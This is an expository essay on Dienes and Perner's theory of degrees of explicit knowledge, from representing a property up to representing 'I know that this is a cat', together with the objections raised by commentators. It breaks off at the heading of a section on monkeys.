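# Degrees of explicitness in knowledge: from representing a fact to representing that one knows it

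## What does it mean for knowledge to be explicit or implicit?

Psychologists call knowledge implicit when it affects what people do but they cannot report it, and explicit when they can. Native speakers use implicit knowledge when they hear that a sentence is wrong but cannot name the rule it breaks. In 1999 the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner argued that this two-way division is too coarse. Knowing a fact involves several elements, and a system may represent some of them and not others, so its knowledge can be more or less explicit. Dienes and Perner define these degrees by internal states and their functions, so the same questions apply to animals and machines as well as people.

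The sentence "I know that this is a cat" has a content, an attitude and a knower. The content is "this is a cat", a proposition, which can be true or false. The attitude is knowing, though a person can also guess, wish or dream that this is a cat. The knower is "I". Each can change while the others stay the same, as in "I know that this is a dog", "I guess that this is a cat" and "She knows that this is a cat". Within the content, Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, separate the property (being a cat) from the individual that has it (this animal), and add that the content must be a fact at a given time. No word in the sentence states this last element, but "know" implies it, since nobody can know that this is a cat unless it is one.

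### How an internal state comes to be knowledge

The theory rests on an older idea in philosophy, the representational theory of mind. On this view, a person who knows, wants or guesses something has an internal representation of it and uses that representation in a particular way. Philosophers often picture these uses as boxes. A thirsty person who represents milk in the fridge will go to the fridge if the representation is in the knowledge box, and to the shop if it is in the goal box. The boxes are a metaphor for functional role, the way a system uses a representation, which determines whether the representation is knowledge or a goal.

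Dienes and Perner point out in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa* that a representation works as knowledge if the system takes it as true and acts on it. The system therefore does not need a further state that differs according to whether the representation is knowledge or something else. Most of the theory builds on this difference between having knowledge and representing that one has it.

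In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1984) concludes that an internal representation is cognitive only if it can help to control behaviour, and can do so because of what it represents. By contrast, when someone pastes a picture of a black horse over a hole in the wall, what the picture shows is irrelevant to its use, since a picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well. A wolf that unerringly picks the sick caribou out of a healthy herd must have some internal means of distinguishing easy prey, or its success would be inexplicable.

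An account of how a physical state can represent something must also explain how it can misrepresent. A map represents a town because people intend it to, but nobody intends a group of neurons to represent a cat. A natural suggestion, close to how neurophysiologists work out what a cell codes for, is that the neurons represent a cat because they fire whenever a cat is there. Dienes and Perner reject this because it leaves no room for error. Suppose a person sees a skunk on a dark night and the cat neurons fire. We want to say that the person has mistaken the skunk for a cat. But if the neurons represent whatever makes them fire, they represent "cat or skunk on a dark night", and there is no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses a small fox instead of a skunk and notes that, on the correlation view, anything that would be an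 error counts as correct as soon as it occurs.

Dretske's remedy was to bring in function. He used "indicate" strictly, so that a state indicates that a cat is present only if one is, and indication cannot be false. But a thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it secretes none. So if the cat neurons have the function of indicating cats, they represent cats, and when they fire in response to a skunk, they misrepresent it as a cat. The function may come from evolution, learning or, for maps and gauges, the people who made them.

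Dretske himself described a case that this does not settle. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen carry tiny magnets, which steer them down into oxygen-poor sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where the sediment lies if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's evolutionary history fits both descriptions. Dretske proposed in 1986 that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have representations with determinate contents. This would seem to rule out error in innate perception, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

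Any vagueness about function carries over into what a state explicitly represents, so the puzzle is a real problem for Dienes and Perner, though probably not a fatal one. They describe their framework as a set of partly independent modules (a notion of representation, the implicit-explicit distinction, the hierarchy and a theory of consciousness), so a reader can, to a degree, reject one and keep the others. They also do not depend on Dretske. In the same paper they start from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, in which a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, and its content is the state of affairs that must obtain for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. Both accounts allow for error, and the later definitions need little more than that.

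A state can carry information only if the system could have been in another state. A doorbell that rang day and night would not indicate that a visitor had come. If one state represents "cat", there must be at least one other for "not a cat" or "not sure". More detailed information requires more states. A tachometer's needle, for example, has a different position for each engine speed. Dretske made this part of his account. In a 1995 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a system represents a property by occupying different states for the property's different values.

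### Defining "explicit" and "implicit"

In ordinary speech people convey more than they state. Someone who says that the present king of France is bald also conveys, without stating it, that France has a king, because the remark makes sense only if there is one. Similarly, calling a neighbour a bachelor conveys that the neighbour is male. Or suppose that someone points to one animal after another and asks "What is this?", and the reply is "cat", then "dog". Each reply means that *this* animal is a cat or a dog, but it names only the kind of animal and has no word for the individual.

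Dienes and Perner apply this everyday contrast to internal states. A system represents something explicitly when it has an internal state whose function is to indicate specifically that. If things were otherwise, a properly working system would be in a different state. The system represents something implicitly when none of its states indicates it, but it must hold for what the system represents explicitly to count as the knowledge it is.

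The honeybee's dance conveys some information explicitly and some implicitly. A forager returning to the hive performs a "waggle run", and the other bees fly off according to its direction and length. The angle of the dance changes with the direction of the nectar, so the dance represents direction explicitly. The dance is also about nectar, because it is for leading bees to nectar. But as Dienes and Perner observe, nothing in the dance varies with whether it concerns nectar or something else, so the fact that it concerns nectar is implicit.

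In *Deconstructing RTK*, Perner and Dienes (1999) count a supporting fact as implicit only if it is necessary for the explicit part to have the meaning it has. Someone who thinks "bachelor" therefore implicitly represents being male but not containing DNA, even though bachelors are made of cells that contain it. This was their reply to the psychologist James Hampton, who had suggested that the theory would make the DNA implicit too. Logical consequences are also excluded, so a mathematician who knows Peano's axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, does not thereby implicitly know all the mathematics that follows from them. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on a distinction between what defines a concept and what is merely true of the things it applies to, which philosophers have disputed since Quine attacked it in 1951. Perner and Dienes concede that the matter is unsolved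 and rely on linguistic intuition, which is firm for "this" and "nectar" but may not be for less clearly defined concepts.

A sharper objection came from Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999), who argued that the theory leaves implicit knowledge inert because it traces every observable effect to a representation that is at least minimally explicit. Perner and Dienes replied that all implicit knowledge has an explicit core, which does have effects. Their point can be illustrated by a person whose mind can only distinguish cats from lions. In the "cat" state, the person says "cat" and smiles; in the "lion" state, the person says "lion" and runs. The particular animal remains implicit, but it caused the state, and the smile is appropriate only because a real cat is there. On their account, the causes lie in the surroundings for what is implicit and in internal differences for what is explicit.

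This answers the general objection to implicit knowledge, but it means accepting that whatever stays implicit makes no internal difference of its own. Showing that a system explicitly represents something therefore requires finding an internal difference whose function is to track that thing. Behaviour that fits the facts is not enough, because the fit may be due to the surroundings.

The definition also covers knowledge that isn't in words, because a state with the function of indicating cats can be an image or a pattern of neural firing as easily as a word. Several commentators complained that the theory was too linguistic, which is understandable because it starts from sentences such as "I know that this is a cat." But Perner and Dienes hoped that the analysis would lead to experiments that do not depend on the subject's command of language.

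### Why a new definition was wanted

By the 1990s "implicit" was a common word in psychology, and researchers mostly explained it in terms of consciousness. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, distinguished explicit memory, which people express as conscious recollection, from implicit memory, which improves performance on a test without conscious recollection. In 1993 Arthur Reber, who had pioneered the study of how people learn artificial grammars, defined implicit learning as learning that happens largely without conscious attempts to learn and without explicit knowledge of what one has learned.

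Defining implicit knowledge as unconscious knowledge picks out interesting findings, but it gives "implicit" no meaning of its own. The claim that implicit knowledge is unconscious becomes a tautology, and nobody has explained why implicit knowledge should be unconscious. Such definitions also inherit all the difficulties of the word "unconscious". Years later, Paul Reber (2013) still objected that they need a precise account of consciousness, and that implicit and explicit memory are hard to separate because healthy people often acquire both at once.

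Dienes and Perner first defined "explicit" by what a system represents, without mentioning consciousness, and then asked why explicitness, consciousness, voluntary control and the ability to report tend to occur together in people. *What is special about "implicit" and "explicit"?* (1999), a commentary, accepted that their analysis of two types of knowledge was interesting but doubted that these two words were the best basis for a theory. The doubt has some force because "implicit" already had an established use in laboratory research, but the distinctions themselves don't depend on what they are called.

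Applying the definitions to "I know that this is a cat" gives a five-step scale. Each line adds one element that the system represents explicitly, and the rest stay implicit.

1. The system represents a property: "cat".
2. It also represents the individual that has the property: "this is a cat".
3. It also represents that this is a fact: "it is a fact that this is a cat".
4. It also represents the attitude, namely that its relation to this fact is one of knowing.
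5. It also represents the knower: "I know that this is a cat".

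## Which parts of a known fact can a system represent, and which can it leave out?

The first three steps of this scale concern the content of knowledge. At the second step, a system that represents "this is a cat" needs something that stands for the animal and must attribute being a cat to it. Philosophers call this attribution predication. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, distinguish representing the individual from predication using notation from logic. F stands for a property, such as being a cat, b stands for a particular individual, such as the animal in front of the observer, and Fb attributes the property to the individual.

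Since the content must also be a fact at a given time, its complete form is "Fb is a fact now". Its four components are the property F, the individual b, the predication, and time and factuality, which Dienes and Perner count together. The individual can also be an event. If b is last night's party, F might be the property of being a dance, and G that of having had a certain guest.

Dienes and Perner claim that these components have a rough order, so that a system that explicitly represents a later one must also explicitly represent the earlier ones. Without this order, the theory would still list ways in which knowledge can be explicit, but there would often be no answer to which of two systems knows something more explicitly.

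### How one word can convey a whole fact

A system could know that this is a cat while representing only "cat". In what the philosopher Peter Strawson called the naming game in 1959, one person points to animals and another answers "cat" or "dog". A player who says "cat" knows that the animal being pointed to is a cat, which is more than knowing about cats in general or having the concept of a cat. Anyone who understands the game learns this fact about the animal from the one word.

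A smoke alarm in a kitchen works similarly. It has one state for smoke and another for no smoke, but none for "kitchen". Its owner still learns that the smoke is in the kitchen, because the alarm hangs there. If someone moves the alarm to the bedroom without telling the owner, the owner will go to the wrong room when it sounds. Dienes and Perner note the same limitation in knowledge. When the individual stays implicit, the system's conclusions are valid only while it remains in the situation that produced the knowledge.

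The commentators Westerberg and Marsolek denied that the individual can stay implicit even here. They argued that the player must represent that "cat" applies to this particular animal to be able to answer the question. Perner and Dienes replied that the player can say whatever comes to mind first. Seeing the animal makes "cat" more likely to come to mind, so the answer will be right more often than chance. The player may afterwards infer that the word applies to this animal. Perner and Dienes give the same explanation of how people can name words shown too briefly to notice.

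The reply shows that a bare "cat" state could produce correct answers, and physiology gives some reason to think that such states exist. The visual system first encodes features such as colour and shape separately and only later binds them into one object. So "red" might sometimes reach higher brain regions without any information about what is red. Perner and Dienes point out that "red" alone could still influence behaviour, whereas it is hard to imagine what a link to an object could do if the property had been lost. One would expect this asymmetry from their ordering, but evidence that the brain binds features late does not show that unbound features ever guide a person's answers.

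### The permitted combinations

A system could in principle represent any combination of the four components, which gives fifteen combinations if it represents at least one. The ordering reduces these to four cases, and the second has a variant.

| Case | Explicit | Implicit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Property | Individual, predication, time and factuality | F: "cat" |
| 2a | Property and individual | Predication, time and factuality | F and b, unconnected: "cat", "this animal" |
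| 2b | Property and predication | Individual, time and factuality | "has the property of being a cat" |
| 3 | Property, individual and predication | Time and factuality | Fb: "this is a cat" |
| 4 | All four | None of the content | "Fb is a fact now" |

The difference between cases 2a and 3 may be hard to see until there are two animals. A system that represents "cat", "dog", "this animal" and "that animal" without connecting them cannot tell which animal is the cat. When only one animal is in view, the system doesn't need the connection, because the surroundings determine which animal "cat" applies to.

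Two requirements rule out the other ten combinations. One is that the system must represent the property, which excludes seven. Dienes and Perner distinguish what a message makes explicit from what the sender's mind must make explicit, so a sender can represent the property without expressing it. In the naming game, a player who has to say which of two animals is a cat can point to the left, which picks out the individual and conveys that it is a cat without any sign for "cat". But to know where to point, the player has to look at each animal and go into one state if it is a cat and another if it is not. Similarly, a player who is asked "Does it have the property?" and answers "It does" states only the predication, but must have distinguished cats from other things to answer. This player need not represent which animal is on show, so case 2b is possible.

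The other requirement, that a system cannot represent factuality without representing everything else in the content, excludes the remaining three. To distinguish a real state of affairs from a fictional one, a system must be able to specify the state of affairs, which requires representing an individual, a property and the connection between them. Dienes and Perner make the same argument about time. A system that can distinguish "this is a cat" from "this was a cat" must be able to represent what is or was the case. Time can therefore stay implicit only when it is the present. A system that represents nothing about time can still know how things are now, because its states change with its surroundings.

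These constraints apply to one representation at a time. A person might represent that there is some fact involving cats and, separately, be in a bare "cat" state caused by the animal in front of them. Factuality would be explicit in the first representation while the individual was implicit in the second. This does not break the rule, because the first representation does not implicitly contain "this is a cat". There could be some fact involving cats even if this animal were a dog. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the ordering harder to test, because researchers who find an apparent violation must also show that a single representation produced it.

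### A game that reverses the order

Barber, another commentator, agreed that some combinations are impossible but devised a game in which the individual is explicit and the property is not. On each turn, one of several individuals is highlighted, and the player says which one. For example, a spotlight moves along a row of people and the player calls out "Anna", then "Omar". The individual is explicit because the player has a different internal state for each person. The property of being in the spotlight is not explicit because the player has no state for it. But anyone who follows the game learns from "Anna" that Anna is in the spotlight.

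The argument about pointing does not apply to Barber's game. A player who points to a cat must have checked whether each animal is a cat. In Barber's game, the spotlight draws the player's attention to the right person, so the player does not have to check whether each person is in it or represent that distinction internally.

Perner and Dienes called this an intriguing counterexample and conceded part of the point. They replied that it seems to work only for special properties such as being highlighted, which describes how Anna and the player interact more than it describes Anna herself. They concluded that whether something can stay implicit depends on its causal relation to the observer. But they maintained that an asymmetry remains, because the player must represent some property, such as the look of Anna's face, to identify an individual at all.

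This revision weakens the original claim more than it may appear to. The original claim was that a system which explicitly represents an individual must also represent the property it attributes to that individual. Under the revised claim, the system must represent some property, though not necessarily that one. In Barber's game, the player represents Anna's face and leaves the spotlight implicit, which satisfies the revised claim but contradicts the original. The revised claim may also be open to dispute. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that vision tracks a few objects using something like pointers, which stay attached to the objects without encoding their properties. If so, a system might pick out an individual before it represents any of its properties.

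The rule is probably still good for ordinary properties. Being a cat does not usually make an observer attend to the cats and ignore everything else, so the observer needs an internal state that separates cats from other things. But the rule depends on the task. The naming game leaves the individual implicit because someone presents one animal at a time, and Barber's game leaves the property implicit because a light selects the person. To tell which parts of a fact a system represents, we first need to know which parts its surroundings supply.

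### Why factuality needs its own marker

For a simple enough mind, adding "is a fact" to "this is a cat" would be redundant. In 1991 Perner described young infants as having a single model of the world. Such an infant takes everything in the model to be true and acts on it, so marking an item as true would achieve nothing. But the infant also cannot consider something false without believing it. If "there is milk in the cup" entered the model while the cup was empty, the infant would try to drink.

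Pretend play shows why this is not enough for older children. A child who holds a banana to one ear and talks into it is treating it as a telephone. If "this is a banana" and "this is a telephone" both went into the same model, the child would become confused about bananas and telephones. The psychologist Alan Leslie pointed out this danger in 1987 and called it representational abuse.

One remedy is to keep "this is a banana" in the knowledge box and "this is a telephone" in a separate pretend box. The pretend box controls the child's actions during the game, and the knowledge box takes over when the game ends. Dienes and Perner accept that this may be enough for switching between playing and acting seriously. But it does not explain how the child can *know* what it is pretending. For that, the child has to represent the pretence inside the knowledge box, with a marker that stops the child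 from taking it as true.

In their notation, if b is the object in the child's hand and T is being a telephone, the child's knowledge box contains "Tb is not a fact". The child asserts that Tb is not a fact, and so represents Tb without asserting it. The philosopher and logician Gottlob Frege struggled with this difference between representing something as true and asserting it. The system still needs the knowledge box, because the marker "not a fact" has an effect only if the system takes "Tb is not a fact" as true.

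The same device would let a child represent the past ("this was the case and now that is") and understand that a dog in a picture is not a dog in the room. Perner reviewed evidence that children begin to pretend, understand change over time and understand representations at about 18 months. One shared ability would explain the timing, but many things change in children at that age. The commentator Boucher emphasised the explicit representation of time, which autistic children find difficult. Perner and Dienes thought a more general ability to keep different contexts apart might be the driving force instead.

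#### Is the marker part of the content?

The philosopher Gregory Currie objected that nothing added to a representation's content can distinguish fact from fiction. A novel can contain the words "it is a fact that" and still be fiction, so the difference must lie in how the system uses the representation. Perner and Dienes agreed, but argued that a system can use two representations differently only if something inside it distinguishes them. That internal difference has the function of separating fact from fiction, so by their definition it represents the distinction explicitly.

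This answer raises a problem because the same reasoning applies to the knowledge box and the goal box: whatever keeps a system from treating its goals as facts is also an internal difference with that function. Perner and Dienes accept that such markers are representations. Their target article, however, said that the system had no state for indicating that something is knowledge, and that the attitude of knowing therefore stayed implicit. To reconcile the two, they distinguish procedural from declarative knowledge, roughly knowing how from knowing that. A marker that only makes the system use a representation properly gives it procedural knowledge of the difference between facts and goals. The system knows *that* something is a fact only if the marker is itself part of what the system takes as true. The distinction is workable, but it means that finding an internal signal that separates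 facts from goals or suppositions does not settle whether a system knows that something is a fact.

Some systems lack even a procedural distinction between knowledge and goals. Perner and Dienes imagine a robot that learns to find its way to one particular goal. If the goal changes, the robot has to relearn much of the layout of its surroundings, because it stored the layout together with the goal. Perner and Dienes infer from goal-devaluation experiments that rats presumably keep their knowledge of the surroundings separate from their goals. In these experiments, researchers make a reward less attractive and observe whether the animals stop working for it.

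It is less clear that pretending requires declarative knowledge. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich suggested that an infant might switch into a pretend mode without knowing that it is pretending. Perner and Dienes concede that this is possible but doubt that it happens. They cite the "knowing smile" that the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget noticed in infants at play. They add that people often act without being aware of their reasons but do not seem to pretend without being aware of it. Both points rest largely on intuition, and an infant might smile because the game is fun.

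#### Can a system refer to facts without an explicit idea of factuality?

In a weak sense, even a thermostat refers to facts, because it switches on the heating in response to what an observer would call the fact that the room is cold. A bird that flies from a hot place to a cooler one responds to a fact in the same sense. But neither behaviour shows that the thermostat or the bird divides the world into objects and properties, or distinguishes what is so from what is not.

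Thinking in terms of facts requires more. A person who understands "this apple is green" can consider whether it is true before deciding, and knows what would make it true. This does not require an explicit understanding of factuality, if that means being able to represent the rules for applying the idea of a fact. People mostly follow these rules without being able to state them, as they do with the rules of grammar.

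Dienes and Perner use "explicit" in a less demanding sense. Their marker must distinguish facts from non-facts within what the system knows, but the system does not need access to a general rule about what makes something a fact. The argument is therefore compatible with their hierarchy. It is still a reason not to infer too much from a child's or an animal's success, because an observer can describe many kinds of behaviour as responses to facts even when the system itself does not distinguish facts from non-facts.

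A further step in the argument is that someone who says "this apple over here is green" must understand that a person across the room would call it "that apple over there", and that either of them could be wrong about its colour. If thinking about facts always required this, it would involve some understanding of belief, and the step from factuality to attitude would be smaller than Dienes and Perner suppose. This seems right for adults who have mastered words such as "here" and "this", but it is not obvious why a system that marks some of its representations as suppositions would need to understand other observers at all. The understanding of belief in question is also only implicit, since it consists in following the rules, and the hierarchy allows a system to represent factuality explicitly while its attitude stays implicit.

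### When the parts of a property stay implicit

In the cases so far, a component stays implicit because of how the system uses its representations or because the surroundings supply it. Information can also stay implicit inside a property, as "male" and "unmarried" do in "bachelor". Dienes and Perner call this property-structure implicitness. It can occur at any step of the scale, so even a person who represents "I know that he is a bachelor" may leave the parts of "bachelor" implicit.

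The commentator Overskeid argued that anyone who represents a compound property must explicitly represent its parts. Perner and Dienes answered with an experiment that Roberts and MacLeod published in 1995. People learned to recognise members of a category such as red triangles, then saw displays without colour and had to indicate which shapes could belong to the category. Those who had learned with full attention could pick out the triangles, but those whose attention had been diverted during learning were rather poor at it.

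On Perner and Dienes's interpretation, the distracted learners represented red triangles but did not separately represent triangles. They may have had a mental state that responded to triangles only when red was present. The function of such a state is to indicate a triangle *as part of a red triangle*, so it does not explicitly represent being a triangle. Distraction might also have weakened learning in general, so the result supports this interpretation only to the extent that the distracted learners did worse with the separate parts than with complete red triangles.

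Philosophers call a similar case nonconceptual content. Someone who has the concepts "green" and "small" can recombine them with other concepts to think of things that are green and large, or small and red. The philosopher Ron Chrisley defines content as nonconceptual when at least some of its parts cannot be recombined in this way. For example, a mind might represent green-and-small as a single condition without having a general-purpose state for either green or small.

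Perner and Dienes suggest that when a person performs an immediate action, such as reaching for a cup, the representation controlling it probably mixes features of the cup with features of the movement, because that is an efficient way to guide a hand. Such knowledge is hard to put into words because its parts do not match the speaker's concepts, and thinking about it may not help. In Plato's *Meno*, a teacher's questions lead a boy to work out a result in geometry from what he already knows. Perner and Dienes deny that this makes the hidden structure of a property explicit, because the boy is drawing logical consequences, which their definition excludes.

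### Objections about language and effects

The linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy gave a more specific version of the complaint that the theory is too linguistic. He argued that predication is a feature of language. If so, animals and infants could never get beyond the lowest step, and looking for predication in them would be pointless.

Perner and Dienes replied that predication requires very little of what makes language special. The system needs enough structure to connect a property with whatever has it, but the representation of the property needs no further structure and could be an image. People recognise many faces they could not describe, and they attribute each face to a particular person. Animals must also be capable of predication if they can keep track of which property belongs to which item, an ability psychologists call variable binding. An animal that has seen a red square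 and a green circle, for example, would have to distinguish them from a green square and a red circle, which combine the same four properties differently.

This seems a good answer, and it suggests a nonverbal test, but it is less helpful for factuality. The evidence for an explicit distinction between fact and fiction comes mainly from pretend play, and Perner and Dienes acknowledge that even anecdotal reports of pretence in apes are scarce. They add that an animal might be able to represent factuality but see no point in pretending, so its failure to pretend would not settle whether it has this ability.

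Perner and Dienes also use the hierarchy to answer Jiménez and Cleeremans's complaint that implicit knowledge would be inert. They point to the explicit core of such knowledge and add that more explicit knowledge can have more varied effects, because it involves more internal distinctions. A system that represents only "cat" can say "cat" or behave as one does around cats. If it also represents which animal is the cat, it can distinguish that animal from others. If it represents factuality, it can treat a real cat and an imaginary one differently.

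Two other commentators, O'Brien and Opie, said that on this view the implicit piggybacks on the explicit. Perner and Dienes thought the dependence runs both ways, because without the particular animal there would be no "cat" state on this occasion in which anything could be implicit.

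## What must a system represent in order to represent that it knows?

A system at the third step of the scale represents "it is a fact that this is a cat", which is only about the cat. At the last two steps, the system also represents that its relation to this fact is one of knowing, and that it is the one who knows. What this requires depends on what knowing is. In their target article, Dienes and Perner therefore list the conditions that make a representation knowledge, then consider what it would take to represent each one.

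### Four conditions and four metarepresentations

Suppose that an experimenter shows the word "butter" on a screen, and a participant called Anna knows that the word is "butter". Call her internal representation of this R. It counts as knowledge because it meets four conditions:

- Anna possesses R.
- R is accurate, because the word on the screen really is "butter".
- Anna takes R as accurate, so she relies on it in what she says and does.
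- R has a proper cause, such as Anna's seeing the word in the normal way.

Anna would not know the word if any of these conditions were missing. If she thinks the word is "butter" but it is "button", she is mistaken. If "butter" is correct but she dismisses it as a daydream, she has an accurate representation that she does not rely on. If she is convinced that the word is "butter" only because she is hungry, she is right by luck, which the condition about causes excludes.

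Nothing in the list requires Anna to think about R. A bird that sees a worm and pecks at it possesses an accurate representation of where the worm is, relies on it, and has it because the worm is there. The bird therefore knows where the worm is, even if it has no idea that it has representations. Its knowledge is attitude-implicit. To represent the attitude, a system must represent that the conditions hold, and for this it needs metarepresentations, which represent R *as* a representation. There is one for each condition:

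- (0) There is a representation, R, with the content that the word is "butter".
- (1) R is accurate.
- (2) The holder of R takes it as accurate.
- (3) R has a proper cause.

The other three depend on (0), since a system cannot represent that R is accurate without referring to R. Representing (1) is different from representing factuality, though the two are easy to confuse. "It is a fact that the word is 'butter'" is about the word, whereas "R is accurate" is about how a representation compares with the word. A young child might distinguish real telephones from pretend ones without understanding that a thought can be right or wrong.

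Although they depend on (0), the metarepresentations can mostly occur separately, as the experimenter's thoughts about Anna show. The experimenter can think that "butter" has crossed Anna's mind and leave everything else open. If the word was "button", the experimenter can think that Anna takes R as accurate although it is not. If Anna believes that she only imagined the word, the experimenter can think that R is accurate although Anna does not take it to be. A lucky guesser has an accurate representation without a proper cause. The exception is that (3) implies (1), at least if a proper cause means that R was produced by the fact that the word was "butter".

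A system might therefore represent only part of the attitude of knowing. For example, it might represent that it relies on R but nothing about where R came from. Going from factuality to attitude takes several steps, and a test that detects one may not detect the others.

Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that the four conditions conflate two standard philosophical accounts of knowledge. Smith argued that because each metarepresentation corresponds to a condition, the metarepresentations are inadequate if the conditions are. Smith's underlying complaint was that the account misses the link between true reasoning and knowledge.

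Perner and Dienes answered that their conditions mainly describe a causal account, on which a representation is knowledge partly because of how it came about. They added "(true)" after "accurate" only to indicate how the causal condition relates to the logical side of knowledge. They thought a reader could hold either account, and they could not see how the choice would affect the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge.

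They seem right about the distinction, because neither the definition of "explicit" nor the levels within content use the four conditions. But their answer is not enough for the level of attitude, because what a system must represent in order to represent that it knows depends on what knowledge is. Someone who proves that there is no largest prime number knows this because the proof is sound, and it is odd to say that the fact about primes caused the belief. If knowledge of this kind rests on reasons, then (3) should be "R rests on good reasons", which requires more than representing where R came from. The scale would keep its order, but its fourth step would require more for some facts than for others.

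### From "it is known" to "I know"

The metarepresentations do not specify who holds R. A system could represent "it is known that the word is 'butter'" and leave the knower implicit. If a system only ever represents its own knowledge, it can have one state for facts it knows and another for things it merely supposes, without a state that varies with who the knower is, because the knower is always the system itself. The knower becomes explicit when the system can also represent that somebody else knows, so that "I know" and "she knows" are different internal states.

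Making the knower explicit also links the metarepresentations more closely. The experimenter can consistently think that R is accurate but that Anna does not take it to be accurate, whereas Anna cannot consistently think this about herself. "My thought that the word is 'butter' is accurate, but I don't take it to be accurate" would be irrational, much like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It would also be irrational for her to think that she takes the thought to be accurate but that it isn't. So when a rational agent considers its own present representation, (1) and (2) imply each other, although neither implies the other when an observer thinks about someone else.

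The connection with (3) is looser. If Anna learns that R came from her hunger and not from the screen, she has a reason to stop relying on it. Taking R as accurate therefore commits her to R having some legitimate origin, though she need not know what that origin is. Dienes and Perner note that a person may insist that they know something while having no idea why they know it.

A rational agent ought to accept these implications, but an actual mind may not infer them. Evidence that a person or an animal represents one of the four conditions therefore does not show that it represents the rest.

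In their later papers, Dienes and Perner treat the attitude and the knower as a single final stage, with examples such as "I see that the word in front of me has the meaning butter". Combining them is probably harmless for human adults, since people who think about whether something is known usually have in mind someone who knows it. Separating them matters more for a creature that might monitor its own knowledge without understanding that others have knowledge too.

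### Why the attitude requires the whole content

A diagram in the target article uses arrows to show what each component of knowledge requires. A system can represent the knower only if it represents the attitude, and it can represent the attitude only if it represents the whole content, including factuality.

Knowing is a relation to something true. "Cat" alone is neither true nor false, so "I know: cat" is incomplete until it is clear what is supposed to be a cat. To represent that it knows that this is a cat, a system therefore has to represent the individual, the property and the predication of the property to the individual. It also has to represent factuality. An accurate representation is one whose content is a fact, so a system that cannot distinguish facts from suppositions cannot represent any of its representations as accurate, and therefore cannot distinguish knowing from imagining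 or wishing.

This is convincing for the full attitude of knowing, but much simpler systems can do something that resembles it. A player in the naming game might have one internal state for a cat in plain view and another for a cat half hidden by a bush, and say "cat, sure" or "cat, not sure" accordingly. The player does not represent the individual, because someone else presents one animal at a time, but the player's internal state still varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

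On Dienes and Perner's definitions, this state need only indicate how good the view is. It would make the attitude explicit only if its function were to indicate something about a representation, for example that the representation is accurate. The ordering therefore still holds, but only because the definitions set a high standard for representing an attitude. An animal or a person could give well-judged signs of certainty without meeting that standard.

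Like the rules about content, this rule applies only within a single representation. Someone might think "I know something about this animal" while a separate, bare "cat" state prompts the answer "cat". The attitude is explicit in the thought, while the individual is implicit in the "cat" state. This does not violate the rule, because the thought is not itself knowledge that the animal is a cat.

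### One fact at every level

Dienes and Perner illustrate the levels with a person who sees the word "butter" flashed on a screen. The table adds the intermediate steps. Whatever is explicit in one row is also explicit in the rows below it.

| Made explicit | What the system represents | What it can do | What it cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | "butter" | Name "butter" more readily as a dairy product, and guess the word more often than chance | Attribute "butter" to the word on the screen |
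| Individual and predication | "The word in front of me is 'butter'" | Tell which of two words is "butter" | Distinguish how things are from how they were or might be |
| Time and factuality | "It is a fact that the word in front of me is 'butter'" | Represent the event later as past, and consider what would follow if the word were different | Distinguish knowing the word from guessing it |
| Attitude | "It is known that the word is 'butter'" | Treat the word as known and not as a guess | Distinguish its own knowledge from someone else's |
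| Knower | "I know that the word is 'butter'" | Report with confidence that it knows the word | Nothing in "I know that Fb" is still implicit, although parts of the property may be |

The difference between the top row and the rest shows up in which questions a person can answer. Someone who represents only "butter" does not represent that any word appeared, so they have nothing to report when the experimenter asks "Which word did I just flash?" They may do better if the experimenter invites a guess, because they can then say the first thing that comes to mind.

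Knowledge in the bottom row is metacognition, or cognition about cognition. Dienes and Perner also link this row to consciousness, using the theory that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it.

Each level sets an upper limit on what a system can do. A person whose representation is fully explicit might still decline to answer, and an animal might represent that it knows something without having any way to show it. Evidence for a level has to come from behaviour that would be impossible at the levels above it in the table.

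### Knowing that one knows a name

The commentators Bibby and Underwood proposed a counterexample to the ordering. Someone who meets a stranger can think "I know that she has a name" without knowing the name. The words "I know" make the attitude explicit, but the name is missing from the thought.

Perner and Dienes replied that this would violate the ordering only if the thought amounted to knowledge of the name. In the naming game, the player's "cat" does amount to knowledge that this animal is a cat, even though the animal is implicit. But someone who knows only that a stranger has a name does not know the name, even implicitly. Their knowledge that the stranger has a name is fully explicit.

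They found a harder case in the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone thinks "I know this person's name, but I can't bring it to mind." The person does seem to know the name. They answered that "know" has two meanings. If it refers to what is in long-term memory, somewhere in the person's mind there is an explicit representation such as "This person's name is Susan." If it refers to what is available at the moment, the person does not know the name. Thinking "I know her name" then doesn't supply the name, just as thinking "*He* knows her name" wouldn't.

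Dienes and Perner later developed this difference. People know their times tables even when they are not thinking about them, so knowing in this sense is a disposition rather than a momentary mental state. Dienes and Perner call the corresponding momentary state thinking with conviction. On this view, a person with a name on the tip of their tongue is thinking with conviction that their memory contains the name. That thought can be fully explicit. It can also be false, since a person can feel sure of knowing a name they never learned and so misrepresent their own memory.

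The reply works, but it relies heavily on restricting the ordering to single representations. The conviction that one knows the name is separate from the stored name, so the ordering allows almost any combination of explicitness across the two. The reply also assumes that the stored memory links the name to the person. If that memory contained only a tendency to say "Susan" on seeing a certain face, the predication might not be explicit anywhere. The ordering would still hold, since the feeling of knowing and the tendency would be separate, but the claim that the name is explicit "somewhere in the mind" would not.

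### Monkeys that fail to report a light

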